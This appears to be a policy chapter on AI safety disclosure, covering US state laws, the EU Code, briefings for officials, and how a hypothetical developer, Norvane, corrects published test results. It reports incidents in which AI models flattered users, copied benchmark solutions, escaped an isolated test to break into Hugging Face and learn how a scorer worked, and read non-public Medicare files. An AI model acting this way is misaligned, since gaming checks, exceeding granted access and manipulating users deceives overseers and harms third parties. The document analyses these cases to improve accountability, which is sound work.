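A notice has room for only one or two sentences, so other questions belong in an FAQ. Two of the six questions below are easy to answer in a way that sounds responsible but misleads.

| Question | Misleading answer | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | "Yes. Lantern 2 has passed our safety tests, and pharmacists reviewed its answers about medicines. Like any AI, it can make mistakes." | "Not for every use. We asked it 1,000 questions about medicines in English, and 6 answers were dangerous even with our safety filter on. Some apps from other companies do not use the filter. Ask a pharmacist before you take or change a dose." |
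| What should I not use it for? | "Do not rely on Lantern 2 for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice." | "Do not use it to choose a dose, to decide whether to stop a medicine or in an emergency. Take extra care in languages other than English, where we have not tested its answers about medicines. You can use it to prepare questions for your pharmacist." |

"Passed" implies a pass mark, but Norvane never set one. Answering "yes" assumes that every reader would accept six dangerous answers in 1,000, and a parent giving medicine to a baby may not. "Like any AI" makes a danger Norvane has measured sound like a general fact about the technology.

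The misleading answer to the other question is close to Google's wording. It would mislead readers if Norvane used it, because Norvane's release notes promise "safer answers about medicines", and someone who reads both the notes and the answer will probably take the warning for legal boilerplate. The accurate answer names decisions that people can recognise when they face them. The analyst who asked about unintended uses lacked this information.

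| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who checked it? | "We did. Our staff wrote the questions about medicines, and pharmacists judged the answers for us. We paid an outside company, Corrib Lab, to read a separate test about a dangerous pathogen, but it did not test Lantern itself. No government agency has checked our results." |
| What was not tested? | "Answers about medicines in other languages, in long conversations or with web search, which is on in our chat product. We also have not compared Lantern with a pharmacist." |
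| Which version am I using? | "Look under the chat box. This FAQ is about Lantern 2. We never ran the medicines test on Lantern 1." |
| What should I do if an answer looks wrong? | "Do not act on it. Ask a pharmacist, or call the emergency services if someone has already taken a dangerous dose. Then use the report button so that we can look into it." |

Norvane should date each FAQ answer and link it to the relevant test in the system card. Tessel can't copy the FAQ into its own app, because most of the answers would be wrong with the filter off and parents asking in Portuguese.

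## Reports and briefings for regulators

Tessel can test its own assistant, but a regulator who wants to know whether Lantern could help someone make a pathogen mostly has to rely on what Norvane reports. Norvane's reporting duties depend on where it offers the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of the most powerful models, and the European Union's Code of Practice has a chapter for them.

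The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and they impose their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Suppose Lantern and Norvane exceed both thresholds.

### What California requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the core of the law known as SB 53, requires Norvane to publish a transparency report when it releases Lantern or a substantially modified version. The report must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It must also summarise Norvane's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It must summarise any other steps Norvane took to follow its *frontier AI framework*, the published document describing how it handles catastrophic risks. A system card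 that contains all this counts as the transparency report.

"Catastrophic" has a narrow meaning here. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), the risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Norvane therefore has to summarise its pathogen test but can leave out the medicines test and the drink-spiking figures, since a wrong dose or a spiked drink harms one person at a time.

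The law does not expressly require developers to list what they did not test. For example, Norvane must name the thirty languages Lantern supports but not the single language in which it ran its medicines test, so readers could easily assume the test covered all thirty. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law has lighter reporting rules than SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed in 2024, and that lawmakers removed requirements to disclose testing.

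A company's own framework can partly fill this gap. If Norvane promises in it to test every model with its safeguards off and then doesn't, it can't truthfully report that it followed the framework. But it can avoid this constraint by promising less.

California also requires confidential reports on *internal use*, meaning a company's use of its own models for work such as research. Every three months, Norvane must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The company may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made these risk assessments public. According to the committee's analysis, lawmakers made this and several other changes, including dropping independent audits, to address opponents'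 concerns.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats California's list for the transparency report almost word for word, so Norvane could use one document in both states. New York requires a little more of the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Under New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), a company needs the agreement of the state office in charge to report on internal use less often than every three months. The company must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

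New York has spent this autumn preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. The state opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A new state centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help review companies' frameworks (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The centre's work could matter more than the wording of the act, because officials who have only a company's summary can't tell whether the testers tried hard.

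Lawmakers have also proposed a stricter version. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, not yet law, that would require annual outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audits start a year later.

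The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that the Illinois General Assembly produced before the governor's signature, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports any material departure from the rules, and the developer must publish that report, with redactions, within 30 days. The bill also requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format to help others verify claims about models. Norvane's release notes should not suggest that an auditor's finding that it followed these rules is a finding that Lantern is safe.

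California, by contrast, passed laws in September 2026 on who may audit AI companies but did not require audits. An audit may reduce a company's liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations for further laws, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but the recommendations do not change what Norvane has to report now.

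### What the EU Code adds

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues ask developers to disclose much more, though mostly in private, in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025). The chapter covers models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risks. Developers that sign the Code send the EU's AI Office a *Model Report* by the time they put such a model on the market.

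The report must justify in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable and state the safety margin, which is the gap a developer leaves between the risk it estimates and the most it would accept, in case the estimate is wrong. For drink spiking, Norvane estimates 40 answers a month, with a range that goes up to 73, and would act at 100. Samwald and colleagues list errors that the margin should allow for, including weak elicitation, the poor record of similar assessments and the chance that someone gets around a safeguard.

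Norvane must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the pathogen risk, one such condition is someone outside the company becoming able to retrain Lantern, and Norvane must update the report if that happens. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. Norvane can't make that comparison because its staff only asked 20 plain questions. To comply with the Code, it would have to run a better test.

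The Code also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show little about how often a model fails. If 6 answers in 1,000 are dangerous, five random samples have only about a 3% chance of including one (1 − 0.994^5). An official would need about 500 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and developers must provide any examples that materially affect the understanding of a risk.

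The samples are more useful for judging the test itself. Five exchanges from the pathogen test would show an official that Norvane's staff asked bluntly and gave up at the first refusal. Because the selection is random, Norvane can't show only its five best attempts.

However, the Code does not require developers to express risk in numbers. A developer may rate a risk "moderate", so officials in Brussels may encounter the same undefined terms as readers of a system card. The Code also does not expressly require a list of untested conditions, though several of the required entries would reveal many of them.

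| | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of risk assessments | Public summary | Public summary | Public, machine-readable summary | All relevant results, to the AI Office |
| Why the risk is acceptable | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly | Detailed reasons, safety margin and conditions under which they fail |
| What the developer did not test | Not expressly | Not expressly | Not expressly | No list, but uncertainties, assumptions and limits of safeguards |
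| Samples from tests | No | No | No | At least five per relevant evaluation |
| Outside involvement | Summary of its extent | Summary of its extent | The same, plus a yearly audit | Available outside reports, or reasons for having no evaluator |

The public gets much less from the EU's system. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must publish a summary only if the model could pose more risk than others on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce that risk. Signing is also voluntary. CSET expects regulators to presume that signatories comply with the Act, which gives companies a reason to sign, but Meta refused. A regulator in Brussels may therefore know far more about Lantern than one in Sacramento, but journalists in both cities have only the system card.

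### The ban on misleading statements

All three state laws forbid frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" claims about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how the developers manage it. The laws also forbid large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. "Materially" excludes trivial errors, and "misleading" can cover a statement that is literally true.

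The ban does not apply to a statement by the company that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a manager sincerely believes that Lantern is harmless and says so, but never looked at the test records, the statement may have been made in good faith without being reasonable. If Norvane tested carefully and somebody later discovered an unforeseeable attack, its earlier statement could meet both conditions even though it turned out to be wrong.

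The table applies the text to four sentences that Norvane might publish. A court could interpret the text differently.

| Statement | Does the ban cover it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Lantern cannot help anyone make a biological weapon." | Yes | Hard to defend. Twenty plain requests are not a reasonable basis for "cannot". |
| "We found no sign that Lantern could help a novice make a pathogen." | Yes | True, but possibly misleading if Norvane leaves out how little it tried. |
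| "Lantern refused all 20 of our plain-English requests. We did not try to get around the refusals." | Yes | True and clear about its limits, so Norvane should not need the exception. |
| "You can rely on Lantern's answers about medicines in thirty languages." | No, since this is not a catastrophic risk | Other laws on misleading advertising may apply. |

The possible fines are small for companies of this size. The California committee reports that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Under New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), a large developer faces fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same limits. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue. New York's act gives the public no right to sue over a violation, so enforcement depends on the Attorney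 General.

### Whether liability makes reports vaguer

Some people fear that such bans will make companies write less. A lawyer at Norvane might worry that one overlooked log could disprove "Lantern refused all 20 requests", but "We assessed biological risk and judged it acceptable" would be hard to disprove. The lawyer could also point out that the ban covers statements, so Norvane can't make a false one about a test it never mentions. And if someone is injured and sues under another law, a published limit could be evidence that Norvane knew about the problem.

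On the other hand, a stated limit on testing stays true whatever the model does later. If somebody uses Lantern to make a pathogen next year, "Lantern cannot help" will be false, and prosecutors will ask what evidence Norvane had for the word "acceptable". The statement "We did not try to get around the refusals" will still be true. Norvane's records of what it did and didn't test would also help it show good faith.

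A stated limit is legally safer than a broad reassurance, but it may not be safer than silence. The ban therefore gives Norvane a reason to delete "cannot" from its report, but little reason to add the sentence about refusals. To get that kind of information disclosed, a law has to require it, as the EU Code does with the conditions under which a justification fails. California could do the same by adding the important untested conditions to its list of required summaries, which would make leaving them out a violation in itself.

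There seems to be no study of how reports changed after California's ban took effect in January 2026. In its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published five months later, Anthropic still admitted that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. This counts against the strongest version of the lawyer's argument, but outsiders can't know what the company's lawyers removed. The good-faith exception should also have reduced the pressure, since lawmakers added it in response to critics of the bill.

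A rule that makes a senior officer certify each filing, as in New York's proposed bill, could lead the officer to insist on seeing the evidence for every statement, or to ask for a filing with fewer statements.

### What a company may withhold, and from whom

Norvane has good reason not to publish its pathogen prompts. California lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. New York and Illinois have nearly identical rules.

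These rules apply to text that a company removes from a document. California requires only summaries, so Norvane could write a summary that never mentions the prompts and have no redaction to explain. The section also doesn't require Norvane to send the full text to the state, so officials would have to know it exists and find another way to obtain it.

In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, except where national security laws require them. The public version can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. In Illinois, the independent auditor sees the unredacted material, while the state receives a redacted audit report.

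Full access helps only if the office has people who can judge what they receive. It also means that another organisation has to keep dangerous material secure. Publishing a redacted version avoids both problems, but readers then have to trust the company about what it removed.

When the full text can't be public, McCaslin and colleagues propose an attestation from an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute. They suggest this for information that would help an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea. An example question from a pathogen test could do both. STREAM flags several entries where these problems are likely, but lets developers use attestations for other entries if publication would reasonably seem against the public interest.

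An attestation can mislead if it is too short. "Corrib Lab has reviewed the withheld material" sounds like approval. Norvane could write this instead:

"We removed our 20 pathogen prompts and Lantern's replies because they could help an attacker. Corrib Lab, which we paid, read all of them. It confirms that the prompts were direct requests in plain English and that Lantern refused each one. It did not test Lantern, and it has no view on whether a more skilled attacker would succeed. We will keep the full text for at least five years."

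An official can use this description to decide whether to ask for the prompts. They may well decide not to, since the description already shows the test's weakness.

### The unpublished White House framework

Governments also withhold information about testing. On 4 August 2026, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for voluntary tests of frontier models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that the public will not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, who gets early access to the models or how the government reaches its conclusions.

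Londoño argues that outside evaluations are meant to give people a second opinion on a company's claims, and that a secret evaluation can't do this. Outside researchers can't check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound. Critics may suspect political favouritism if the government approves a model, and the company's supporters may suspect it if the government restricts one. He also asks whether a company would still be liable for a false safety claim after the government had accepted it.

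There are serious arguments for some secrecy. Londoño himself accepts that details of the tests could help people plan cyberattacks. Published test questions can also end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. And companies may tell officials more about unreleased models if competitors can't read the reports, which is part of the reason for keeping reports on internal use confidential.

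These reasons justify withholding test questions, attack methods and trade secrets, but they are much weaker for the definition of a covered model, the list of participants and the general criteria. An attacker gains little from knowing that a company took part. Some criteria might reveal which weaknesses worry the government most. Officials may need to remove a few, but they could describe and justify those removals, as California requires companies to do. Londoño's proposal of targeted restrictions therefore seems better than keeping the whole framework secret. His article is an opinion piece responding to a news report, and the White House may have reasons that neither mentions.

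Until the framework is public, companies should be careful when they refer to it. If Norvane writes that "the US government tested Lantern", many readers will assume that Lantern passed, and nobody can tell them what passing means. Norvane could instead write: "Lantern took part in the government's voluntary tests. We may not disclose the criteria or the results, and taking part does not mean that the government approved the model." If the rules forbid even this, it is better not to mention the tests.

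### A one-page briefing for an official

An official without technical training may have ten minutes to read about Lantern before a meeting. Neither a 200-page card nor a summary that calls the risk "low" is much use then. The EU Code's rules for late reports suggest what to put first. If the AI Office accepts that a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, it must send its reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and any important changes in the wider risks.

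Norvane's briefing on the pathogen risk could follow this outline. The example is invented, including the staff disagreement in the last row.

| Entry | What Norvane writes |
|---|---|
| **The decision** | Should your office ask us for a stronger test before we release Lantern 2 in three weeks? We do not need your approval to release it, but we would consider waiting. |
| **What we know** | Our staff asked Lantern 20 times, in plain English, for help making a dangerous pathogen. It refused every time. |
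| **What we do not know** | Whether it would help someone who tried harder. We did not try to get around the refusals. Even a model that answered 1 in 7 such requests would refuse 20 in a row about 5% of the time. |
| **What would change our assessment** | We would be more worried if specialists got useful help from Lantern with its safeguards off, or if someone stole the model's files. We would be less worried if specialists tried for two weeks and learned nothing they could not find in a textbook. |
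| **Who disagrees** | Our head of biosecurity wants that two-week test before release. Our head of product thinks the refusals are enough. Corrib Lab read the requests and replies but did not test the model, so it takes no side. |

The decision comes first because it determines which facts the official needs. If the official were deciding whether to warn hospitals about wrong doses, Norvane would need a different page, with the results of the medicines test. A briefing that tries to cover every risk will probably turn back into a short system card.

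The entry on what Norvane knows contains only facts that an investigator could check in its records. Norvane should keep its own judgement of the risk separate from the result. The next entry, on the gaps, needs as much space as the facts, since a single line about "some remaining uncertainty" would make the gaps seem minor.

Each event in the fourth row should be something the official could ask about or might hear of, such as a stolen file or a two-week test. "New evidence" would be too vague to act on, whereas a specific event lets the official ask a specific question at the next meeting.

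Companies will be most tempted to cut the last row. STREAM includes an entry for notable disagreements over the results and another for how long staff had to interpret the results before release. Both are useful here, because an official can't judge a technical dispute in ten minutes but can ask the head of biosecurity to explain it. Norvane can give roles instead of names to protect its staff. If nobody disagreed, it should state who had the chance to disagree.

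California's ban on misleading statements is not limited to published documents, so it presumably also covers what Norvane's staff tell the official in the meeting. They should leave the page with the official, and it should include the date, the version of Lantern and the name of someone to call. The official may not read it again until something has gone wrong, and by then Norvane may have changed the model.

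## Correcting the record after release

Suppose Norvane retrains Lantern in May to make it friendlier and doesn't repeat the medicines test. The figure of 6 dangerous answers in 1,000 still describes the test accurately, but it may no longer describe the model people are using. New tools can have the same effect. If Norvane connects Lantern to a pharmacy's ordering system, a wrong dose that would previously only have appeared on a screen can be ordered and delivered. The risk can also change while the model stays the same, for instance if a hospital starts using it to draft discharge instructions.

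In these cases the report was right when Norvane published it. But if the pharmacists graded the answers against an outdated list of maximum doses, the figure was wrong from the first day. A correction should state whether the figure was wrong from the start or became wrong later, so that anyone who based a decision on it in April knows whether that decision was sound at the time or should be looked at again.

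### When the EU Code requires an update

Measure 7.6 of the EU Code (Samwald et al.) requires a developer to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The measure gives five examples of such grounds.

| Ground for an update | How it might apply to Lantern's pathogen risk |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in advance has come about | Someone outside Norvane can now retrain the model |
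| The model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, or will | Norvane lets Lantern operate laboratory software |
| Its use, or the products that contain it, have changed materially, or will | A company that sells synthetic DNA builds Lantern into its order form |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | A competitor's model helps someone grow a pathogen |
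| The tests have lost their validity, much better methods exist, or the assessment looks materially inaccurate | Researchers show that plain requests reveal almost nothing about what a model knows |

The developer has a "reasonable" time to finish the update, but the measure doesn't define "reasonable". But when the developer changes the model on purpose and releases the change, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before the release.

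Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with three exceptions. They can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and access haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every risk. The first exception applies even though an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people find new uses for it. The general duty still covers that case, but only if the developer notices the increased danger.

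Each update includes a changelog with a version number, the date, and how and why the report changed. The AI Office gets access to the update within five business days of the company approving it, so a slow approval delays that access.

Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines. A developer must first report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send further reports at least every four weeks and record what it doesn't yet know. These reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The measures on incident reporting do not expressly require the developer to tell the victim.

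### Four corrections from OpenAI

OpenAI has had to correct or complete its public record several times since 2025. The four cases below differ mainly in what OpenAI had told readers beforehand and how long readers waited for the correction or missing information.

| Case | First claim | What OpenAI or others found | How soon, and to whom | Had OpenAI marked the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Very little, in sparse release notes | The model flattered users, and no launch test covered this | To the public: briefly after 4 days, fully after 7 | No |
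| SWE-bench Pro, February 2026 | Other developers should report scores on this test | About 30% of its tasks were broken | To the public, after about five months | Partly ("not perfect") |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Models escaped an isolated test to find its answers | Earlier warnings, about 700 agents and a different main motive | To Hugging Face the same day, to the public the next day, in full after five weeks | Partly ("preliminary findings") |
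| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Nothing | An agent had read non-public files on a government server | To the agency after about five weeks; the government told the public | No |

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. Three days later, OpenAI began to withdraw the update because the model had become *sycophantic*. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

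OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the sycophantic model came to be released. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it now describes as "the wrong call".

OpenAI had published a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, three days before the longer one. Willison (2025) criticised the shorter post as "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. The longer post is more useful because it identifies the missing test, so readers can infer that GPT-4o's earlier updates probably went out without such a test too.

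Nobody could have learned of the testing gap from the release notes. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it prominently, and it concedes that the notes contained too little information. It promised to explain known limitations in future, even for small updates. That is an improvement, but it wouldn't have helped here, because OpenAI didn't know about the flattery. Before launch, it could have written, "We have no launch test for flattery or emotional reliance." In its longer account, OpenAI doesn't mention amending the old notes.

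### A recommended test with broken tasks

SWE-bench Pro asks models to change real software projects. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) introduced it as harder and more realistic than its predecessor, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) rejected the older test because many of the tasks OpenAI audited were faulty and models had seen some of the answers in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It warned that the new test was "not perfect", referring to leaked answers, but didn't mention auditing the new tasks for faults.

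OpenAI later did that audit and retracted its recommendation in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of all tasks), while experienced engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions, and others accept incomplete ones. The best score had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 200 to 249 tasks are broken, only 482 to 531 are sound, so at least 56 of those passes came from broken tasks. Some of these passes may be incomplete fixes that weak checks accepted, and others may be copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the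 projects' histories.

Outsiders had seen problems too. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* says OpenAI's recommendation came "yesterday". It also includes an account by someone who audited the whole set, found 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable and reported this to the test's maintainers but got no reply. A public deadline for answering such challenges, like the one Dhar and colleagues propose for their cards, might have led to an earlier retraction.

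OpenAI retracted the recommendation plainly and showed its method. But it only advises developers to "carefully examine results", and it doesn't list which of its own system cards report scores on the test. OpenAI also uses capability measurements in safety decisions, so a reader might want to know whether any of those decisions relied on this test.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It told Hugging Face that day and published an account the next day.

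In that account, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and disclosed that it had run the test with reduced safeguards. It later added updates dated 28 and 29 July above the original text, so readers can compare them. For example, the original mentions "an even more capable pre-release model", and the first update explains that this was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. OpenAI referred Axios reporters to this update for their article *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

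OpenAI took longest to disclose what its staff had noticed before the break-in. In the July account, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which was accurate but incomplete. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, adds that an internal team had seen an agent get forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

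Outside investigators also changed OpenAI's explanation that the models were after the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then let them return twice, giving them fuller records on one of those visits after they had pointed out gaps in the data. But the investigation did not cover earlier incidents in OpenAI's training or the company's own investigation process, so the report can't confirm that OpenAI has now disclosed every warning it missed.

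Hugging Face also revised its account. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, lists edits by both companies and argues that revisions like these are not a sign of failure, though silent ones would be. That seems right. But the dated updates leave out the many developers who use GPT-5.6 Sol. That model took part in the attack, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention its system card, so developers have to work out for themselves whether anything in the card needs to change. The technical report helps a little by explaining that the agents ran without the safeguards that customers get.

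### The Medicare email

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent read both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief executive had met Australia's deputy prime minister nine days earlier, and the subject didn't come up. Under the EU Code's five-day limit, the notice would have been about a month late, if the access counted as a serious breach. (Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called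 it minor.)

The government also lost time. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody read the email for about 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Albanese complained about how long disclosure had taken, as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (2026).

The wording of the notice may have made it easier to overlook. OpenAI opened by notifying the agency of a security vulnerability it had found while reviewing its models' activity. Someone sorting a general mailbox could take that for a routine report of a software flaw. An opening such as "On 18 June, one of our AI models ran commands on your server without permission" would have been harder to overlook.

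An MP later asked Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, whether staff had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he didn't think so but would check. Guardian Australia then reported that staff had used it for parts of the text, which people reviewed before sending. Because Kwon had said he was unsure, his answer was easy to correct.

OpenAI broke no reporting deadline in Australia because none existed. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notifying was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty. In November the government announced a bill, planned for next year, that would create this duty and a new regulator. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report on time should get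 some protection from penalties. That protection matters because a company that fears punishment has a reason to keep reviewing an incident before it tells anyone. The length of the reporting period is still undecided.

### A correction notice for Lantern

Suppose a hospital pharmacist tells Norvane that the list of maximum doses used in its medicines test is out of date. Norvane has all the answers regraded, and the number graded dangerous rises from 6 to 15. It could publish this notice.

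| Entry | Norvane's notice of 12 June |
|---|---|
| **Old statement** | "With our filter on, pharmacists judged 6 of the 1,000 answers dangerous." This appeared in our system card, summary box and FAQ. |
| **New statement** | With our filter on, 15 of the 1,000 answers were dangerous. The true rate could be 9 to 25 in 1,000, or higher on new questions. Without the filter, 52 were dangerous. We had reported 40. |
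| **Reason** | Our list of maximum doses was out of date for some children's painkillers. The old figures were never right. Lantern itself has not changed. |
| **Dates** | A hospital pharmacist told us on 2 June. We finished grading the answers again on 9 June. |
| **Versions affected** | Every copy of Lantern 2, in our chat product and in other companies' apps. |
| **Developers** | Switch the filter on. If you used our list, grade your own tests again with the new one. Replace the old figures wherever you published them. |
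| **Users** | If Lantern gave you a painkiller dose for a child, check it with a pharmacist before you give any more. |
| **Our decision** | We promised to stop answers about doses if a monthly check found more than 13 dangerous ones. This was a different check, but we have applied the same limit and stopped them. |

Norvane quotes the old statement because readers need to recognise the claim they relied on. The two dates let them judge the delay, which in the Medicare case was disclosed only under public pressure. The entry on versions gives information that users of GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out for themselves. In the two rows of instructions, "Carefully examine results" would be too vague, because a parent needs to know which doses to check.

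If Norvane had found the error but not yet regraded the answers, it should still publish the notice, because parents need the instruction before the final count is ready. The new statement would be "We do not know the correct figure yet", and the notice would give a date for the next update.

### Reaching people who saw only the first version

Norvane should put a correction notice at the top of every page that carried the old figure, including translations, and keep the old version available under its date. Few people return to a system card they have already read, so the notice will mostly reach new readers. Norvane then has to contact the people who have already acted on the old figure.

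Developers are the easiest to reach because they have accounts. Norvane can email each company's technical contact and show the notice in the console where developers manage the model. Tessel then has to warn its own customers, who may never have heard of Norvane, so the email should include a short message that Tessel can translate and send to them.

To reach users, Norvane could search its logs for people who asked about children's painkillers and show them the notice in the chat window. Some people will dislike having their conversations about health searched. Showing the notice for several months to anyone who asks about medicines would be less intrusive, but it would miss parents who don't come back. The targeted warning seems justified when a wrong dose could injure a child, provided that software does the search and staff don't read the conversations.

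Norvane should phone officials as well as email them, and treat the notice as undelivered until someone confirms reading it. Norvane can find journalists who used the old figure by searching for it, then ask each outlet to correct its article.

When a result is corrected, the hardest people to find are those who have built something on it. The Center for AI Safety used SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. As it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, it checked its set-up by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The match was good evidence that both had run the test the same way, but both would have run the same broken tasks. A retraction has to reach projects like this one, or the old result will keep circulating under another organisation's name. Norvane could give every published result a permanent identifier and let anyone who reuses it subscribe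 to changes.

Nobody seems to have measured how many readers of a system card learn of a correction. Two weeks after the notice, Norvane could ask 200 developers how many of Lantern's 1,000 answers were dangerous. If many still give the old figure of 6, Norvane should contact them again by another route.
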